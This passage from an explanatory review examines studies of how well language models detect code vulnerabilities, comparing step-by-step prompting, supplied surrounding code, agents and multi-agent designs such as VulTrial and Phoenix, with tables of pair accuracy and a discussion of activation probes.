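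An analysis based only on the relevant lines would still hold after the edits, so the drop suggests that the models' explanations depend partly on incidental features of the code. Lu and colleagues also say they deleted comments that revealed the flaw when they made the edited programs. If the originals kept those comments, the loss of these hints may explain some of the drop.

### Do step-by-step prompts make the reasoning sounder?

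Another test by Lu and colleagues bears on the earlier question of whether a reasoning model benefits from being asked for steps. They gave several models 114 functions from SVEN, half of them vulnerable, and compared a direct question with a step-by-step prompt. The direct question also asked for an explanation, so both prompts produced reasoning to check. The table shows accuracy when answers had to identify the right cause and the prompts didn't name a weakness type.

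| Model | Reasons by default | Direct question, % | Step-by-step, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53.5 | 59.6 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Reasoning | Yes | 64.9 | 65.8 | +0.9 |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B | No | 33.3 | 48.7 | +15.3 |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B-Reasoning | Yes | 34.2 | 46.5 | +12.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Reasoning | Yes | 57.9 | 54.1 | −3.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed, going from 69.3% to 70.2%.

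The results for the two versions of Qwen3-8B are what we would expect if built-in reasoning made step-by-step prompting redundant. The Llama results don't fit that explanation, because both versions gained about the same amount. With so few functions, the standard error of each change is around 6 points, and only the Llama gains are clearly larger than that. The Llama models also started from very low scores, and neither reached 50% with either prompt, which is the score a model would get by labelling every function safe.

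When the prompt named the weakness type, the benefit disappeared. No model gained more than 2 points, and Qwen3-8B lost 9.

Lu and colleagues then designed a method, DAGVul, to make the verdict depend on the steps. It trains a model to write its reasoning as a graph. Some steps state facts taken directly from the code, such as the size of a buffer. Every later step must cite the steps it relies on, and every line of reasoning must end in either a confirmed flaw or a reason why that path is safe. The model first learns from examples of such graphs. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for complete graphs that reach the right conclusion.

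With an ordinary step-by-step prompt and no extra training, Qwen3-8B identified the right cause in 44 of the 57 vulnerable functions but raised 33 false alarms on the patched ones. After DAGVul training, it identified the right cause in 33 and raised only 3 false alarms, for an accuracy of 76%. Accuracy was 54% with the same reinforcement learning but ordinary written steps, and 63% when the prompt asked for a graph and the model had no extra training. The graph structure therefore seems to help mainly when a model has trained on it. However, the test is small, and a citation in the text does not prove that the model used the cited step to reach its verdict.

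### Information that the verdict does not reflect

A model might also hold useful information about a function without using it in its answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk looked for such information in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. They averaged the activations over each function and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier (here logistic regression), on these averages to separate vulnerable functions from patched ones. They always tested the probe on projects that were not in its training data.

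The probe gives each function a score, and it gets a pair right if the vulnerable version scores higher than the patched one. This is easier than judging each function alone, which requires a cutoff score for calling a function vulnerable. To compare written verdicts on the same scale, Cichoń and Dmitruk counted a pair as half right when both versions got the same verdict. They also measured the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the code was vulnerable, without letting it write anything. Random guessing would score 50% on each measure.

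| Model | Reasons before its verdict | Written verdict, % | Probability of "yes", % | Probe, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 51.6 | 55.1 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 54.8 | 49.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 56.1 | 47.3 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 57.1 | 44.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 50.1 | 44.8 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 49.7 | 51.4 | 80.8 |

The prompt asked for the verdict first, so Llama and Gemma wrote their reasons too late to influence it. The Qwen models reasoned first, and their verdicts were somewhat better but still much worse than the probe's.

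The figures of around 81% overstate what the probe detects, because patches usually add code. The patched version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so a rule that always picked the shorter version as the vulnerable one would beat the probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore looked separately at 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the probe ranked a median of 78% of these pairs correctly, so length alone cannot explain the result. A baseline that used only the words and symbols in the code ranked 64% correctly.

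The probe seems to detect the kind of code that patches add rather than vulnerabilities themselves. On the 125 pairs in which the patch removed code, its median accuracy fell to 55%, close to chance. In the patched `strip_newline`, for instance, it could be detecting the extra comparison with 0 and nothing about the empty string that makes the comparison necessary. Its accuracy was also nearly the same in models whose verdicts differed widely in quality, so it reveals little about which models understand the code. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not train a probe on length-matched pairs alone or try one on an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the signal comes from the text itself.

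They also did not test whether the models use this information. Testing this would mean altering the activations along the direction the probe found and seeing whether the verdict changed, as other researchers have done for truthfulness.

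## Does the model fail for lack of steps or for lack of surrounding code?

Models fail for lack of both steps and surrounding code. Most vulnerabilities depend on code outside the function, so a model that sees only the function can't always tell whether it is vulnerable, whatever the prompt. But extra code helps only if it includes the relevant part and the model works through it, and models still make mistakes when they have the relevant code.

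### What a single function leaves out

`strip_newline` reads outside its buffer if it receives an empty string. Suppose that every call to it in a program looks like this:

```c
if (line[0] != '\0')
    strip_newline(line);
```

The program is safe if an empty string never reaches `strip_newline`. A model given only that function cannot determine whether one does, however many steps it writes.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) argue in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that this problem undermines most research on the subject. They surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading venues and found that in 88% the task was to decide whether a single function was vulnerable. They then took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining these functions, their patches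 and any CVE reports, and judged that 151 of the 300 were really vulnerable. All 151 required information from outside the function to identify. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 52% of them required knowing what another function does, and 40% to 47% required knowing what values callers pass in.

They also tried the reverse with 90 functions labelled safe, and for 82 they could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

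The figure of 151 out of 151 depends on a strict standard, under which `strip_newline` would count as context-dependent because careful callers can make it safe. Most reviewers would still want the length check. A model can also require the check in a pair test if it assumes that callers may pass anything. It would then flag the version without the check and clear the version with it. Missing context therefore limits the score but doesn't force it to zero. Grok 4.3 had a net score of 21.7 in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test when given only the functions, though it may have seen some of the code in training.

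*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used language models and a program-analysis tool to collect the statements that explain each of 1,000 vulnerabilities, mostly in C and C++. This looser standard gave a lower figure, with 70% of the explanations involving more than one function. Double frees and uses of memory after its release depended heavily on surrounding code, while incorrect calculations depended on it much less.

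Risse and colleagues also asked how detectors could score well on functions that don't contain enough information to show whether they are vulnerable. They trained a simple classifier on word counts, ignoring the code's structure. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published result was 0.96, but only 0.11 on DiverseVul, where the best was 0.48. On Devign it scored 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 that a detector would get by flagging every function, though its accuracy of 63% was better than chance. Because the classifier learned these word patterns from each dataset's training portion, the finding is a reason to be wary of fine-tuned detectors' scores, but it is less relevant to prompted models, which get no such training.

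*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) accepts the objection and scores explanations of potential vulnerabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The score is the share of known vulnerabilities that at least one finding matches. It ignores false alarms, so a system can raise its score by reporting more findings.

### Does supplying the missing code help?

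Li and colleagues, who also varied how long a model reasons, make the fullest case that earlier tests underestimated models. Their framework, CORRECT, contains 2,000 pairs from 364 projects, covering 99 CWE types. Each pair comes with the functions the target calls, up to two levels deep, and relevant macros, types and global variables. This context averages about 13,200 tokens, compared with 1,600 for the function itself.

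One of their cases shows how missing code can cause a false alarm. A patched function calls `erealloc` to get more memory and uses the result without checking it. GPT-4o, given only this function, warned that the call might fail and return a null pointer. That concern would be reasonable for the standard `realloc`, but this project's `erealloc` ends the program if the request fails. A human reviewer with only this function could have made the same mistake.

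With the function alone, most of the 13 models were 50% to 55% accurate on the test's 400 pairs. With the context and CORRECT's own scoring, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and got 37% of pairs right. Its net score was therefore about 34, and it reversed only about 3% of pairs.

Some of the rise from about 55% to 67% may come from the different scoring rather than the additional code. CORRECT scores vulnerable code more strictly than a yes-or-no test does, because the model must also give the right cause, but it is more lenient on patched code, where a warning about an unrelated flaw does not in itself count as a false alarm.

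CORRECT's prompt also included the true weakness type and marked the suspect lines, which a reviewer would not normally have. CORRECT used step-by-step prompts throughout, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the steps. Even with these prompts, most models did not score far above chance when given only the function.

Even with this help, DeepSeek-R1 found only about half of the vulnerabilities. The best F1 from any model was 0.71 for incorrect calculations but 0.48 for poor handling of exceptional conditions. GPT-4o was the judge, and its decisions were right in 91 of the 99 cases the researchers checked.

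*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026), a Python study that counted any warning about a patched function as an error, also found a gain. A strong model proposed a possible vulnerability in a function and sent a smaller model to look up code anywhere in the project. On 100 pairs, this raised pair-correct from 19–26% to 30–42%, depending on which of three models did the reasoning. A detector that ignores the code would score at most 25% on average, so luck could explain a score of 30% but not 42%.

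In one case, a function that publishes a draft document first checks the user's permission, so it looks safe. Code elsewhere in the project shows that the check is too general. It confirms only that the user may publish, which the default settings allow anyone to do, whereas similar functions check permission for the specific draft.

The strong model typically exchanged about ten rounds of messages with its assistant before giving a verdict, so it both reasoned more and saw more code. Sun and Meng also found that 26% to 55% of the correctly flagged vulnerable functions came with a flawed explanation, across tests with and without the extra code.

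### Why more code can also hurt

Adding surrounding code without selecting it often fails to improve detection. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) compared prompts containing only the function with prompts that also included the functions that call it or that it calls. The function alone gave the best overall accuracy and F1. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) found that adding unselected context often lowered the accuracy of code models such as UniXcoder, and attributed this to the lack of explicit reasoning about how the added code relates to the function. UniXcoder is a small classifier that writes no reasoning, so this is only indirect evidence about prompted language models.

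In an example from Sun and colleagues, a function in a mail program requests memory through a helper, which returns a null pointer for a request for zero items. The function uses the pointer without checking it. Of the function's 67 direct callers and callees, only the helper matters. Li and colleagues, who trained VULPO-4B, describe a similar flaw in a Linux driver. Qwen3-4B consistently classified such code as safe until it also received the functions that could return the null pointer.

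Sun and colleagues tested how much well-chosen context helps. They gave models either only the code that explained each flaw, with a median length of 2,200 tokens, or just the code that the patch changed. Where the two differed, the fuller context raised pair accuracy by 6 to 16 points across four models, including GPT-5.5. However, they selected that context using the patch and public discussions of the flaw, so their result is closer to an upper limit than to what a reviewer could expect when searching for an unknown flaw.

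### What did steps alone add?

*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compares a plain question with the same question plus an instruction to solve the problem step by step and explain each step before answering. The larger studies of prompts did not include this comparison. The paper's benchmark, JitVul, has 879 pairs from PrimeVul.

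They repeated the comparison with three ways of supplying code. The model received the function alone, received it with up to five similar callers and callees, or worked as an agent that could request callers, callees and definitions. The table shows pair-correct percentages. The worked examples included explanations, so even the results in the "Examples" column involve some written reasoning.

| Model and code supplied | Plain question | Steps | Examples | Examples and steps |
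|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, function alone | 1.0 | 15.0 | 4.4 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o, callers and callees added | 1.0 | 18.7 | 2.4 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o, agent | 17.6 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, function alone | 3.4 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, callers and callees added | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, agent | 12.6 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 14.3 |

Step-by-step prompting alone raised GPT-4o's result from 9 correct pairs to 132. Adding the function's callers and callees didn't improve the result with the plain question, but raised it by 3.7 points with the step-by-step prompt. This would make sense if GPT-4o could use the extra code only when it reasoned through that code step by step.

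Steps alone did not improve GPT-4o-mini's score. Its scores for the function alone and for the agent all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 119, so Yildiz and colleagues probably tested it on fewer pairs. With 119 pairs, the standard error of its best score, 20.2%, would be almost 4 points.

GPT-4o's gain of 14 points may not reflect better detection, because the steps may only have made it flag functions less often. Its F1 fell from 0.66 with the plain question, when it flagged almost everything, to 0.62 with steps. A detector that ignored the code and flagged 82% of functions at random would also get 15% of pairs right and have an F1 of 0.62.

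The published figures allow for a real gain. On pairs, F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*), where *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. Given this formula and pair-correct, and since no share of pairs can be negative, GPT-4o's net score with steps must be between −1 and 15. With the plain question, it was between −1 and 1. Yildiz and colleagues do not list the reversed pairs for each prompt, but they report that reversals usually increased along with pair-correct and that precision stayed around 50%. Both findings suggest that the score with steps is towards the lower end of its range.

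Asking the GPT-4o agent to reason step by step added only 1.5 points. Its standard instructions already told it to write down a thought before each request for code, so the extra instruction was largely redundant.

### Can agents find and use the right code?

Sun and colleagues tested newer models in two agent frameworks. To see whether the agents had trouble finding the relevant code, they hid the rest of the project and told the agents where to look, which barely improved the results. In a check of 100 samples, the agents had looked at 96% of the key statements for the vulnerabilities they found and 87% for those they missed. Failure to look at the relevant code therefore probably explains only some of the missed vulnerabilities.

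They then gave a single prompt and an agent the same relevant code. The agent's pair accuracy was 15 points higher than the single prompt's with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ran with its built-in reasoning switched off, and about one point lower with GPT-5.5.

Since the code was the same, DeepSeek's gain must have come from the way the agent worked through it. We would expect steps to produce this kind of gain in a model that does not otherwise reason. GPT-5.5 may not have needed the help because it was already the strongest model in the test. Running the agent on DeepSeek with its reasoning switched on would have helped separate these explanations, but Sun and colleagues did not do this.

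These scores come from GPT-5.5, which judged each report against the known cause of the flaw. It agreed with human reviewers on only 66% to 78% of reports, depending on which model wrote them. Replacing its judgments with human ones did not change the ranking of the four models, but differences of a few points are unreliable.

### Teams of agents

Other researchers split the analysis among several agents. Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, modelled their system, VulTrial, on a court. The agents see only the function. One lists possible vulnerabilities, another defends the code, a moderator summarises the arguments and a review board decides.

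With GPT-4o, VulTrial labeled both functions correctly in 18.6% of 435 PrimeVul pairs, about twice the 9.2% from a single step-by-step prompt. But the share of pairs with both labels reversed also rose, from 6.7% to 11.5%. The correct share minus the reversed share therefore rose from 2.5 to 7.1 points, a gain of 4.6 points with a standard error of about 3.

*Three Heads Are Better Than One* describes ReasonVul, in which three agents analyse the code in different ways and then debate their conclusions. ReasonVul's reported pair accuracy is 40.0% on PrimeVul, with an F1 of 0.73, and 28.7% on JitVul. If both PrimeVul figures come from the same balanced pairs, they are too high for a detector that ignores the code.

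Phoenix, the system in *Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026), has the highest score, getting 64.4% of 427 PrimeVul pairs right with small open models. It writes a "behavioural contract", a short list of conditions that secure code must meet, then has a model check whether each version meets them. For `strip_newline`, the contract could require that the function never read before the start of the buffer when the string is empty.

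However, Phoenix writes this contract from the vulnerable and patched versions, the CVE description and the developer's commit message. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has no patch or CVE description. Without the contract, Phoenix got 19.9% right, and even then it used a shortened version of the code that another agent had prepared with access to the patch.

Wang and Huang argue that this is not data leakage, because the model giving the verdict sees only one version at a time. They suggest that a project's tests or security policies could supply contracts in practice. They did not test this, so the 64.4% measures how well a model checks a known requirement, which is easier than detection.

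Phoenix limited written thinking to four sentences and switched off long built-in reasoning in models that had it. The large gain therefore came from telling the model what to check rather than from longer reasoning. But the model could still get the check wrong. In 44 of 60 missed vulnerabilities, it confidently concluded that the flawed code met the contract. In one case, it accepted a test that a number was at least zero, which always passes because that type of number can't be negative.

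None of these designs isolates the effect of a prompt, because each one changes several things at once:

| System | Pair-correct for comparison, % | Pair-correct with the system, % | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial, GPT-4o | 9.2 (one step-by-step prompt) | 18.6 | Roles, number of model calls, and a rule that only severe flaws count |
| ReasonVul | 22.1 (best competing method) | 40.0 | Ways of reasoning, number of agents, and debate |
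| DREA | 19–26 (function alone) | 30–42 | Access to the project and rounds of analysis |
| Phoenix | 19.9 (no contract) | 64.4 | Requirements derived from the patch |

A fair test of VulTrial's debate, for example, would give a single agent the same number of calls and the same severity rule.

### Why agents can still find real vulnerabilities

Despite these low scores, AI systems have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. AISLE credits its own system with the 95 CVEs in HoF-Bench, and the VulnLLM-R paper credits its agent with 15 vulnerabilities.

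Such systems can search a project, run code and check a suspicion before reporting it. A weak detector can be useful here if the checks are good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and a model flags 60 of them and half of the safe functions. Its balanced accuracy is 55%, and only about 1% of its 5,010 warnings are right. If later checks confirm half of the correct warnings and one in a thousand of the false ones, the system reports 30 real vulnerabilities and about 5 false alarms.

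The number of discoveries reflects the whole system, including the search and the checks, so it doesn't show whether a step-by-step prompt helps. That would require a comparison with results from the same system without the prompt. The number also leaves out the vulnerabilities the system missed and the work people did to sort through its reports.
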